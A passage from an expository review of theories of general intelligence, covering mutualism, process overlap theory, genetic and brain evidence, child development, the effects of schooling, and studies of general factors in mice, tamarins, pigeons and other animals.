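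There is some direct evidence that abilities help one another. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) found that between the ages of 14 and 25, a larger vocabulary predicted greater gains in reasoning, and better reasoning predicted greater gains in vocabulary.

*Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence* (Savi and colleagues, 2020) summarises a related model in which each person has their own network of facts and procedures, such as a multiplication fact or the method for long division. Each item is either known or unknown. As people learn, links form between items, and linked items are either both known or both unknown. If two items belong to the same linked group in 30% of people, and everyone else has an independent 50% chance of knowing each item, the two items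 will correlate at 0.3 across the population. Links of this kind throughout the network produce a positive manifold, and denser links among related items produce group factors. Two children with the same total score can still have different networks.

### Executive processes as a bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) returns to Thomson's idea of sampling but is more specific about what the tests sample. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, explain that a typical test question needs some domain-specific processes, such as spatial or verbal ones, and some domain-general executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and holding back an automatic response. Many tests use the executive processes, while only a few use any particular spatial or verbal process. No single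 process is necessary for every question, so the theory does not include a general ability.

The executive processes act as a bottleneck. A good spatial process can make up for a weak spatial one, but not for losing track of the question. In the formal model, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of meeting the executive demands multiplied by the chance of meeting the spatial ones. Someone who meets the spatial demands 90% of the time and the executive demands 50% of the time will answer 45% of the questions correctly. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%, but meeting the executive demands 80% of the time would raise it to 72%.

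Kovacs and Conway's theory predicts that people with weak executive processes will do badly on many kinds of question, so scores should correlate more strongly among less able people. Some studies have found this, but van der Maas and colleagues report that it does not replicate consistently. Kovacs and Conway also simulated test scores from their model, which has no single general ability, and found that a hierarchy with a general factor at the top fitted the scores.

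The weak point of process overlap theory is that it doesn't specify the executive processes. Conway and colleagues admit that the original version didn't explain how they work, and say that the evidence doesn't yet favour any one account. Randall Engle's research group thinks a single ability to control attention is involved, while Akira Miyake's favours three separate functions. If Engle is right, and nearly every test needs this ability, the theory comes close to proposing a common cause. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) re-analysed several data sets and found that attention control and the general factor were closely related.

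In *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016) criticise the theory on similar grounds, although Deary had helped to revive Thomson's model. In their view, executive processes are little more than another description of the general factor, because psychologists infer them from the same sorts of test. They also think the theory strongly resembles Mike Anderson's 1992 theory, in which a basic processing mechanism limits every mental task. They compare the mechanism to a cassette player and specific abilities to the tapes, because even a good tape sounds bad on a damaged player.

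### A cause or an index

If several thermometers hang in one room, the temperature causes all their readings, so heating the room raises them together. Statisticians calculate a consumer price index from the prices of bread, rent and many other things. If the price of bread rises, so does the index, but the rise in the index doesn't raise the rent. Psychologists call a variable like temperature reflective, because the measurements reflect it, and a variable like the price index formative, because the measurements form it.

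On Spearman's view, the general factor is a single property that affects scores on many tests, much as temperature affects the readings of many thermometers. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that IQ is instead an index of specific abilities, and the general factor is also an index in Thomson's model and in mutualism. An index can still be useful. Governments can set pensions by a price index because it summarises the cost of living well enough, and an IQ score could predict success at school or work because it summarises specific abilities.

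If the general factor is an index, that would also explain why the general factors from most of the Dutch seamen's batteries agreed so closely. If two batteries each sample widely from the same collection of bonds, their general factors will both approximate the same total and so correlate almost perfectly.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to raise the scores. Changing a cause changes its effects, but an index rises only if some of its components do. High loadings don't reliably show which components to choose. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that, under mutualism, a test can load highly because the ability it measures helps many others, or because many others help it. Training the ability would have wide benefits only in the first case.

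### The evidence for a common cause

Defenders of a common cause can also cite working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, which correlates very highly with reasoning. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal found the two to be nearly identical. Other estimates have been much lower, sometimes because of how the data were analyzed. Deary and colleagues describe two analyses of the same studies. One put working memory's correlation with the general factor at 0.48, and the other put its correlation with fluid ability at 0.85. The first analysis fixed some of its loadings at values from an earlier model, and its figure rose substantially when these were allowed to vary.

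A single working memory capacity might be the common cause of correlated test scores, or very close to it, which would explain why working memory and reasoning scores correlate. According to process overlap theory, they correlate because both kinds of test use some of the same executive processes. According to mutualism, they correlate because working memory helps other abilities. The correlation fits all three explanations about equally well.

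Genetic studies provide stronger evidence. Van der Maas and colleagues report twin-study estimates of 0.5 to 0.8 for the heritability of the general factor, but heritability doesn't show whether the same genes affect different abilities. To find out, researchers compare one twin's score on one test with the other twin's score on another. Suppose one twin's vocabulary correlates with the other's arithmetic at 0.40 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, who share about half as much of their genetic variation. Doubling the difference gives 0.30 as the genetic part of the correlation between the tests. If each test has a heritability of 0.5, the genetic correlation is 0.30/0.5, or 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that the genetic influences on the two tests are the same. Real genetic correlations between abilities are often about this high. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues estimated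 them directly from DNA in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found that one factor explained about 58% of the genetic variance in seven tests.

One would expect this if genes affected a common cause. But no single gene has a large effect, and mutualism can produce genetic correlations too. In the two-ability example, a set of genes that raised the first limit by one point would raise the first ability by 1.04 points and the second by 0.21. Even if completely different genes set the two limits, the abilities would have a genetic correlation of 0.38.

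One genetic finding is harder for mutualism to explain. In several data sets, tests with higher loadings are also more heritable, with a correlation above 0.5. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this only by letting the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, and they acknowledge that such correlations undermine the idea of the model. But critics have questioned the method behind the finding, and the correlations required are very small.

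The evidence from the brain is more modest. Deary and colleagues report that the general health of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, accounts for about 10% of the variance in the general factor. Adding other brain measures raises this to about 20%, at least in older people. Tredoux puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence in adults at about 0.4, which would account for 16% of the variance. The largest scanning studies have found lower correlations, between 0.2 and 0.3.

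Some researchers now think the organisation of the whole brain matters more than any one part. PsyPost's *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* describes a study in which patterns of communication across the brain predicted cognitive ability. Its lead author argues, in Our Narratives' *Ramsey Wilcox*, that this architecture affects every cognitive process and so gives rise to the positive manifold. If so, it would be a common cause, though far more complicated than the mental energy Spearman proposed. Supporters of mutualism could answer that an adult's brain connections partly result from what that person has learnt.

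The psychologist David Geary has proposed a more specific cause, the efficiency of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Savi and colleagues reply that network models remove the need for any such single factor. No biological cause yet explains most of the general factor. In *Those Evenings of the Brain*, Deary, Harris and colleagues (2025) describe a molecular account of intelligence as a goal they are still working towards.

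Deary, Cox and Ritchie suggest a compromise. Many separate features of the brain, some of them unrelated to one another, might together make it more or less efficient, and that overall efficiency might affect every test. The general factor would then be an index of biological features but a cause of test scores. This explanation fits the genetic and brain evidence well, since it doesn't require any one gene or brain measure to explain much. It still needs evidence that overall efficiency exists and causes differences in test scores, and that the separate features don't instead affect different tests directly.

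### Observations that could separate the theories

Correlations from a single round of testing can't show whether scores correlate because of one cause or many, but the theories make different predictions about narrower tests and about what happens when one ability improves.

| Theory | Tests of single elementary processes | A lasting improvement in one specific ability |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Should still correlate | Should not spread to other abilities |
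| Thomson's bonds | Should not correlate | Should raise only tests that use the same bonds |
| Mutualism | Should correlate once the abilities have developed | Should gradually raise other abilities |
| Process overlap | Should correlate much less than ordinary tests | Should spread widely only if the ability is executive |

Nobody knows how to make a test narrow enough to measure a single process. Even pressing a button when a light comes on requires a person to see, pay attention and move. Simple reaction-time tasks correlate with intelligence, which Eysenck took as evidence against Thomson, but Deary and colleagues remark that supposedly elementary tests are never really elementary.

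Experiments that train one ability are more practical. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of working memory training and found that people got better at the trained tasks and similar ones, but showed no convincing gains in reasoning. This counts against any theory that predicts wide benefits from a few weeks' practice at memory tasks. It isn't decisive, because people may have learnt tricks for the tasks without improving their working memory, and because mutualism is more about slow growth in childhood than brief training.

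Genetic data can also help test for a common cause. If genes affect tests only through a common cause, they should affect each test in proportion to its loading. If they also affect some tests directly, the proportions will vary. *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective* (2025) compared these possibilities in four large samples and found support for both. A follow-up, *More Than Just 1 g*, reports that the direct genetic effects were larger for tests of crystallised ability than of fluid ability. These results are evidence that a common cause is not the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence that it is part of the explanation, because mutualism could also produce proportional effects if genes and environment influenced the limits of all the abilities in the same ratio.

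Researchers can also look at partial correlations, which show how closely two tests go together among people with the same scores on all the other tests. In the four-test example, a common cause would leave all the partial correlations between 0.10 and 0.40. In a network where each ability directly affects only a few others, some would be zero. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) applied both kinds of model to the Hungarian version of Wechsler's adult test in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*. Such comparisons are difficult because the usual methods for estimating networks set small partial correlations to zero, so the zeros may come from the method rather than from how the abilities affect each other.

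AI models' benchmark scores also correlate, and the same dispute has started over why. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) considers whether the correlations come from a shared mechanism, or only from shared training data and the tendency of newer models to be better at everything.

In people, more than one theory may be partly right. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, favour a network approach that can combine abilities strengthening one another with overlap between tests and central abilities such as working memory. If so, researchers would need to estimate how much of the positive manifold each mechanism explains. Deary, Cox and Ritchie complained that Kovacs and Conway, who also allow for other influences, had never said how much of it they expected process overlap to explain.

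## How general ability develops in children

The general factor ranks people against one another at one time, but does not measure how much a child's ability has grown since last year. Alfred Binet measured that growth directly. In 1908 he and Théodore Simon grouped the tasks in their test by the age at which most children could do them. A child who could do the tasks for eight-year-olds, but not the harder ones, had a mental age of eight, whatever the child's actual age.

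### Relative and absolute ability

In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern suggested dividing mental age by actual age. Lewis Terman multiplied the result by 100 to get the IQ, or intelligence quotient, so a ten-year-old with a mental age of 12 had an IQ of 120. The formula doesn't work for adults, because scores stop rising with age. A 40-year-old who did as well as an average 20-year-old would have an IQ of 50. Modern tests instead compare people with others of the same age, a method David Wechsler introduced in 1939.

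IQ compares a child with others of the same age, so a child whose IQ stays at 100 may still be improving fast. Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury (2022), in *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children*, tested English schoolchildren on copying patterns with coloured blocks. Those with typical language averaged 22 points at about age eight and 38 at about eleven. The standard deviation at eight was 8 points, so a score of 38 would be equivalent to an IQ of about 130 at eight but only 100 at eleven. A child's intelligence can therefore be described either relative to other children of the same age or by what the child can do.

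People's scores can also rise over a lifetime while their relative standing stays much the same. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied about 1,000 Scots who had taken the same test at 11 and at about 70. Their average score rose from 49 to 64 out of 76, but the scores at the two ages correlated at 0.67, so most people who had done well as children still did well compared with the others. Relative standing is much less stable in small children. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, found that scores five years apart correlated at 0.76 at around age 20, but that stability was low before school age.

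An absolute answer needs a scale that doesn't depend on age. The Woodcock–Johnson tests place both people and questions on such a scale. Someone level with a question has a 50% chance of getting it right, and someone ten points above it has a 75% chance. A five-year-old and a fifty-year-old can both be placed on this scale, and ten points mean the same change in the odds anywhere along it, if the statistical model behind it is correct. But each ability has its own scale, and the method doesn't show how large a gain in vocabulary would equal ten points of reasoning.

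*Binet's Error* (2017) proposes that differences between children of the same age and growth with age depend on different mechanisms. In Mike Anderson's theory, the speed of basic processing mainly explains the differences, and executive processes have more to do with the growth. If so, a bright six-year-old and an average eight-year-old might get the same score for different reasons, and calling both "mentally eight" would hide this.

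### Piaget's stages and core knowledge

Jean Piaget worked on reasoning tests at Binet's old laboratory around 1920 and became more interested in the wrong answers than the right ones. He concluded that children's thinking passes through four stages. Infants think by acting on things. From about age two, children can use words and images to stand for absent things. At about seven they begin to reason logically about concrete objects, and at about eleven about abstract possibilities.

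In Piaget's best-known task, an adult pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, narrow one. Most five-year-olds think there is now more water, while most eight-year-olds know the amount is the same. Piaget thought the older children knew this because they could mentally reverse the pouring. He took this to be a general change in reasoning, so a child who understood it for water should soon understand it for number, weight and volume too.

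The evidence is against Piaget's idea that a child enters each stage in every subject at once, though the order of his stages has held up better. At about six or seven, children typically grasp that rearranging counters doesn't change their number, but they don't grasp the same principle for weight until about nine, or for volume until about eleven. Piaget called these gaps *décalage*, but his theory didn't explain their length. Knowledge of a subject also matters more than he allowed. In 1978 Michelene Chi found that ten-year-old chess players remembered positions on a chessboard better than adults who played little chess, although the adults remembered more digits.

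Core-knowledge theories, which Elizabeth Spelke did much to develop, start from the opposite assumption, that infants are born with separate systems for objects, number, agents and space, each with its own limits. These limits are part of the evidence that the systems are separate. Fei Xu and Spelke found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. Yet when Lisa Feigenson and Susan Carey let slightly older infants watch crackers go into two boxes and then choose a box, the infants chose three crackers over two but had no preference between four and one. If infants relied on a single sense of quantity, they should find four and one easier to tell apart than three and two. A system that tracks individual objects, and can handle only about three, would explain the failure.

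On this view, early abilities are domain-specific, and general ability comes from learning to combine them. Linda Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in the corner of a small rectangular room with one blue wall, then turned toddlers around until they lost their bearings. The toddlers searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, as if using the room's shape but ignoring the colour. Spelke suggested that language later lets children combine shape and colour, through phrases such as "left of the blue wall". However, other researchers found that children of the same age did use the coloured wall in a larger room, so the spatial system may be more open to other information than Spelke thought.

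There is also some evidence of general ability in infancy. Babies who lose interest in a repeated picture more quickly tend to score higher on intelligence tests years later, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. This is compatible with core knowledge, which describes what infants have in common rather than how they differ. All babies could have the same four systems, while some process information faster in all of them.

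*Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span* (2017) takes a position between theories of general stages and theories of separate systems. It draws on eight studies of people aged 4 to 85 and describes cycles in which particular abilities first become closely tied to the general factor and later separate from it. The first two cycles cover roughly ages 2 to 6 and 7 to 11, similar to the age ranges of two of Piaget's stages. The processes most important to general ability also change, from using symbols to drawing inferences and then to understanding logical rules.

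### Whether abilities help one another grow

If abilities help one another grow, as in the mutualism equation, then of two children with the same reasoning score, the one with the larger vocabulary should gain more in reasoning. Strong reasoning should likewise lead to larger gains in vocabulary. Researchers call such effects coupling. If a common cause grows over time, both abilities can grow together without coupling. Cattell's investment theory, in which people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, predicts coupling only from reasoning to vocabulary.

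Kievit and colleagues compared the three theories in 785 people aged 14 to 25, who explained the meanings of words and completed patterns of shapes. About 18 months later, 566 of them took the tests again. The mutualism model predicts each person's gain in reasoning from two things:

change in reasoning = *β* × earlier reasoning + *γ* × earlier vocabulary

A similar equation predicts gains in vocabulary. *β* is usually negative because people who start high have less room to improve, and because some of them were lucky the first time. *γ* is the coupling, which in standardised units was 0.20 from vocabulary to reasoning and 0.14 from reasoning to vocabulary. These effects are small, accounting for about 4% and 2% of the differences in gains, but the model with coupling in both directions fitted the data far better than either of the others. Most of the growth was over by this age, and the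 average reasoning score rose only from 29.0 to 29.6 out of 35.

The team predicted that coupling would be stronger in younger children, whose abilities change faster. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) tested this with 227 children at about ages six, seven and eight. The coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was 0.33 over the first year and 0.45 over the second, both significantly higher than in the older group. The coupling from reasoning to vocabulary was 0.22 and 0.28, which was not a clear increase. To check that their method was not biased towards mutualism, the team simulated 1,000 data sets from a single growing common cause. The method correctly selected the common cause in 999 of them.

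Griffiths and colleagues followed 501 children, including 129 with a language disorder, from about age 8 to 13. The couplings between language and reasoning were about 0.2 to 0.3 in both directions, and the team found no difference between children with and without the disorder. The lack of a difference is less certain, because pandemic school closures left only about 55 children with a language disorder in the final round of testing. If it is right, poor language should gradually hold back a child's reasoning, which would help explain why few children have a language disorder and no other difficulty. In an earlier analysis of the same group, only 14% of those with an unexplained language disorder had the gap between verbal and non-verbal ability that some services had required before offering help.

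Coupling shows that one ability predicts growth in another, but not that it causes the growth. Measurement error alone can produce some coupling. Suppose neither ability changes, vocabulary and reasoning scores correlate at 0.5, and each test correlates with its own repeat at 0.9. Among people with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies are more likely to have been unlucky on the reasoning test, so they tend to do better on it next time. The resulting coupling is about 0.15, as high as the weaker of the two effects in the older group. If the tests correlate with their repeats at only 0.75, it is about 0.24.

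In the 2019 study, Kievit and colleagues corrected for inconsistency among the questions within each test, and their results hardly changed. That correction doesn't remove errors that affect a child's whole performance, such as being tired all morning, but the couplings from vocabulary to reasoning in young children are probably too large for such errors to explain completely.

A third influence could also explain the link between language and reasoning, such as parents who both talk a lot with their children and give them puzzles. Even if better language does improve reasoning, it might do so in several ways. Words could help a child break a puzzle down into rules, or a child who speaks well might end up in a harder class that also teaches reasoning. Griffiths and colleagues call for an experiment to improve children's language and see whether their reasoning improves too.

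### Whether the general factor weakens with ability or age

Spearman noticed in the 1920s that test scores correlated less among ordinary children than among those with special educational needs. He called this the law of diminishing returns. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, whom researchers divided into high and low scorers on a test of verbal reasoning. The first principal component of seven other tests explained 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If the seven tests all correlated equally, these percentages would correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26.

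Not every study finds a clear difference between more and less able children. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The general component explained more variance in the less able half at every age, but the difference was significant only at age 7, and mainly in girls.

Larger reviews support Spearman's claim that the general factor is weaker at higher levels of ability. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) covered 51 studies with 264,300 participants and found that this was usually true in both children and adults. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* found the same pattern in 42,207 German children and adolescents who took part in the standardisation of 20 tests. Some of the effect may come from tests with too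 few hard questions, which bunch the best scores together and so weaken the correlations between tests, but process overlap theory predicts a real effect. In either case, a single total score describes a less able child better than a very able one.

Investment theory predicts that the general factor should weaken as children grow older and develop different interests and skills, while mutualism in its simplest form predicts that it should strengthen as abilities help each other. The 2022 review found neither in children, and only a negligible strengthening in adolescents. The German data showed no significant effect of age. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017), an analysis of 408 studies, did find that loadings rose with age. This result may partly reflect older adults, whose abilities also became more closely related in the 2022 review.

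*Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) may explain why the predicted weakening is hard to find. The study used data from 17,979 American children who were tested seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade, at about age 11. It separated a general factor from factors specific to each subject. The loading of mathematics on the general factor barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.84, but its loading on the mathematics factor rose from about zero to 0.38. The pattern for reading was similar. School seems to give children more ways to differ without making general ability much less important. The study found no sign of regular cycles in which abilities joined the general factor and then separated from it, but the tests were not designed to look for them.

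The correlations between abilities did not strengthen, which is a problem for mutualism, especially if coupling is strongest in early childhood. Its supporters could reply that the abilities had already become correlated before school, or that new subject knowledge cancelled out the increase.

Binet's idea of mental age implies that growing older is the same as becoming more able. Among children of the same age, abler children's scores correlate less with one another, so if the idea were right, older children's scores should also correlate less. In most of these data they don't, which fits the suggestion in *Binet's Error* that differences between ages and differences among children of the same age have different sources.

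### What schooling raises

People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but more able people also tend to stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines 142 estimates, based on more than 600,000 people, from studies that try to separate the two effects.

| How the studies isolated the effect | Gain per extra year |
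|---|---|
| Compared people who had similar test scores in childhood but different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points |
| Compared people before and after a law made school compulsory for longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Compared children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The third method gives the largest figure, but it needs the most caution. It works because children born a few weeks apart can be a year apart in schooling. Many of these studies used tests of reading, arithmetic and science, which schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on such tests and 3.8 on others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

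The first method has the same weakness as the coupling studies, because an imperfect childhood test can't fully account for earlier differences between people. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) makes this objection to the estimate for higher education, but accepts that the evidence on basic schooling is stronger. Some of the best of that evidence comes from Norway, which added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different districts. Each extra year raised young men's scores by about 3.7 points.

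Whether schooling raises general ability is harder to establish. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) points out that schools mainly teach knowledge but might also improve memory and reasoning, either by teaching better strategies or by making pupils use those abilities more. Spearman thought education normally had little or no effect on differences in the general factor.

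Ritchie and colleagues tested Spearman's view in their Scottish group, who took ten tests at about age 70. After allowing for ability at 11, they compared a model in which schooling improved the general factor with one in which it improved particular tests directly. The second model fitted better. Schooling was related to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story, but not to repeating numbers backwards. The evidence is suggestive at best, because all the models fitted well and a general benefit could have faded in the more than 50 years since most of the group left school.

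Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, tested 6,567 American schoolchildren aged 9 to 11. A year of schooling raised crystallised ability by 0.22 of a standard deviation, or about 3.3 IQ points, and fluid ability and working memory by about 2.1 points each. It also raised the children's scores on the general factor by 0.14 of a standard deviation.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A factor score is a weighted sum of test scores, so it rises when enough of those scores rise. If the general factor is an index, schooling raises it by raising the test scores. If it reflects a common cause, then to show that schooling raises that cause, one would also have to show that schooling improves the tests in proportion to their loadings on the factor. The Scottish data suggest that it doesn't.

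### Learning and exploration

A test score shows what a child can do now, which may be a poor guide to how well the child learns. In the 1930s the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky imagined two ten-year-olds who both had a mental age of eight. With hints from an adult, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, but the other could solve only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky thought this difference would matter more for their schooling than their equal scores.

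Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, argues that children and adults are good at different things because they evolved for different roles. Adults mostly have to exploit what they know, acting quickly and effectively to get what they need. Children are free to explore because their parents feed and protect them. Gopnik compares this to a computer search that starts by trying very different solutions, then improves the best one.

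In an experiment by Emily Liquin and Gopnik, players could put blocks on a machine, and some blocks won stars while others lost them. Players who gave up on a type of block after a few losses would never find out that their rule for which blocks lost stars was wrong. Children aged about four to seven tried more of the risky blocks than adults and were better at working out the real rule. In other experiments, Gopnik and colleagues found that preschoolers were quicker than adults to accept that a machine worked only when two particular blocks were on it together.

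Gopnik has said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, only different abilities that often trade off against one another. If exploring widely makes a person worse at using what they know, neither the child nor the adult can be best at both. This is a good argument against treating growing up as a rise along one scale. It is a weaker argument against the general factor, which describes differences among people of similar age, because children who do well on intelligence tests also tend to learn better at school.

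Children have an advantage over adults in only some kinds of learning. They may do well with unusual rules because they have fewer expectations to give up, but adults learn many other things faster. Adults who move to a new country usually learn the language faster than young children during the first months, but after several years the children tend to speak it better.

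## General factors within animal species

Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can talk, and most have been to school, so human scores alone can't show whether the positive manifold depends on language or schooling. Other animals have neither. If the mice or monkeys that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, the pattern can arise without language or schooling.

### Specialised and general minds

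Many biologists had reason to expect no such pattern. The modular account holds that an animal's mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms, or modules, each evolved to solve one recurring problem. Some birds that store food, for example, have an excellent memory for hiding places but no comparable advantage on other problems. Burkart and colleagues treat a mind made only of modules as the default hypothesis. A module works fast, needs little brain tissue and is useful without much learning, whereas a domain-general ability seems to need a lot of extra brain tissue and the animal still has to learn something useful with it.

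Differences between individuals might show which account is right. According to *A Modular Mind?*, finding that different individuals do better in different domains would support modules, while finding that the same individuals do better in every domain would support a general factor.

This test can mislead in both directions. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) points out that some basic property of brain tissue could vary between animals and affect every module at once, which would give even a completely modular species a general factor. A species with general intelligence may also show no general factor, because animals can use general abilities to learn a skill and then practise it until it becomes automatic. Burkart and colleagues call such skills secondary modules. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as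 a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. If each animal has specialised in a different skill, scores on different tests may not correlate.

### Building a battery without instructions

An experimenter can tell a person what to do, but has to train an animal or watch what it does unprompted. The animal also needs a reason to take part, usually food or escape from something unpleasant. If every test offered food, the hungriest animals might score highest on all of them, so a good battery varies the rewards, as well as the senses and movements the tests require.

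*Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* describes some typical precautions in a study of 98 mice. Before testing, experimenters held each mouse for 90 seconds a day, five days a week, for two weeks, so that handling would not upset some mice more than others. The mice rested for three days between tasks. For tasks with food rewards, the experimenters limited the mice to 90 minutes of access to food a day, starting two days before the task.

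Small details of a test can also affect the results. Many memory tests hide food in one of two places, so an animal that guesses still gets the food half the time and has little reason to remember. Tests with more hiding places give a better measure of what marmosets and squirrel monkeys can remember.

### Mice in five tasks

Laboratories often use inbred mice, which are too alike genetically for a study of individual differences. Louis Matzel and colleagues therefore chose a genetically varied strain for the 2003 experiment that *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* summarises. They gave 56 mice five learning tasks:

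- In fear conditioning, the mice learnt that a signal came before a mild electric shock.
- In passive avoidance, they learnt to stay on a platform, because stepping off it had unpleasant consequences.
- In path integration, they learnt a route through a maze to reach food.
- In odour discrimination, they learnt which smell marked the food.
- In spatial navigation, they swam around a pool until they found a platform hidden under the water, and had to remember where it was.

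All the scores correlated positively, and one factor, which the team called general learning ability, explained 38% of the variance. If the five tasks all correlated equally, correlations of only about 0.22 would produce a first principal component of this size.

The result has held up well in Matzel's laboratory, where a larger study of 241 mice also gave 38%. Other laboratories have had less success. Charles Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice and found a first component that explained only 19.4% of the variance, although their analysis included tests of activity and stress. In two later experiments they did find a general factor, but only after leaving such tests out.

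### Tamarins in eleven tasks

Banerjee and colleagues tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, at a Harvard laboratory in 2007. Each task's loading on the general factor is on the right:

| Task | What the monkey had to do | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| A-not-B | Look for food behind a second barrier after five trials with food behind the first | 0.54 |
| Occluded reach | Reach around a transparent barrier instead of straight at the food | 0.45 |
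| Reversal learning | Choose a red or green glove after the rewarded colour had changed | 0.42 |
| Food puzzle | Get half a grape out of a tube with its tongue | 0.40 |
| Object tracking | Keep watching a moving raisin or screw | 0.35 |
| Numerical discrimination | Choose the dish with more pieces of cereal | 0.35 |
| Acoustic discrimination | Stop reacting to a repeated call | 0.30 |
| Exploration | Move around an open box and investigate new objects | 0.29 |
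| Hidden reward | Remember for up to 30 seconds where the food was | 0.29 |
| Social tracking | Watch another monkey through peepholes | 0.25 |
| Targeted reach | Grab a swinging raisin | 0.25 |

The three tasks at the top all require a monkey to hold back an obvious or habitual response. Three of the four at the bottom arguably don't test cognition, since there is no correct amount of time to spend exploring a box or watching a neighbour.

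The squares of the loadings average 0.13, so the factor explains about 13% of the variance, compared with around 40% in human batteries. The method calculates each loading as a square root, so the absence of negative loadings is not in itself evidence of a general factor. Better evidence is that the monkeys' estimated general ability correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a task 64.5% of the time, leaving out ties. When the team repeated a similar calculation on random scores 10,000 times, only 2.4% of the runs gave better predictions than this. The tamarins therefore probably have a weak general factor.

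### Pigeons in four tasks

In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) gave 22 pigeons a battery of touchscreen tasks, though not every bird completed all of them. In the first task, the birds learnt which picture of a food went with which picture of an animal. In the second, they learnt to peck a blue circle rather than a yellow one, or the reverse, and the correct colour then changed five times. In the third, they had to remember for up to eight seconds whether a circle had been red or green. This task gave two scores, one for accuracy without a delay and one for how well accuracy held up as the delay grew. In the fourth, the birds had to peck whichever of eight circles lit up, as fast as they could. The battery took each bird 84 days on average.

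The correlations were not all positive. Fast birds were, if anything, less accurate on the memory task, with a correlation of −0.49 midway through training. The analysis gave two components of similar size, one mainly for memory and reversal learning and the other mainly for speed and learning the picture pairs. The speed score mixes the time a bird needs to decide with the time it needs to move, which gave Flaim and Blaisdell a reason to leave that task out. When they did, all four remaining scores loaded positively on the first component, which explained 44% of the variance. They take this as evidence for a general factor like the human one.

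Still, the evidence is weak. The first component would explain at least 25% of the variance even if the four scores were unrelated. The correlations among the scores averaged 0.22, two of the scores came from the same memory task, and learning the picture pairs had a loading of only 0.25. The birds were also between 1 and 18 years old, and the older ones tended to be slower and worse at learning the pairs. The older birds had also taken part in more experiments, and there were too few birds to separate the effects of age and experience.

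### Batteries with no clear general factor

In song sparrows, the scores formed two factors, and some tasks did not load on the first. The same birds' scores also varied a lot from year to year. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) found that in wild Australian magpies, three tasks about objects and places were grouped together, while remembering where another magpie had found food formed a separate component. Without the social task, the results would have suggested a single factor.

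*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2018) examines how much the evidence for a general factor in pheasants depends on the choice of tasks. The team reared chicks under identical conditions, and 31 completed all nine tasks. These included solving two sets of colour problems, remembering which of ten wells held a mealworm, getting food out of a transparent tube, and catching a worm that moved jerkily on the second hand of a clock. The nine tasks together gave no significant factor. The team then analysed every possible set of six tasks. Of the 84 sets, 14 gave a significant factor, explaining between 28% and 35% of the variance, so a study that used only one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

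### How strong the correlations are

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between cognitive tests in animals. The average was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.185 means that whichever of two animals did better on one test would also do better on another about 56% of the time. At 0.4, a typical correlation between human tests, this would be about 63%.

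Poirier and colleagues consider this fairly weak support for general intelligence. It is consistent with the many reports of a single factor that explains about a third of the variance. If six tests all correlate at 0.185, the first principal component explains (1 + 5 × 0.185)/6, or 32%, of the variance, but it would explain 17% even if the tests were unrelated. A common factor fitted to the same correlations would explain just 18.5%.

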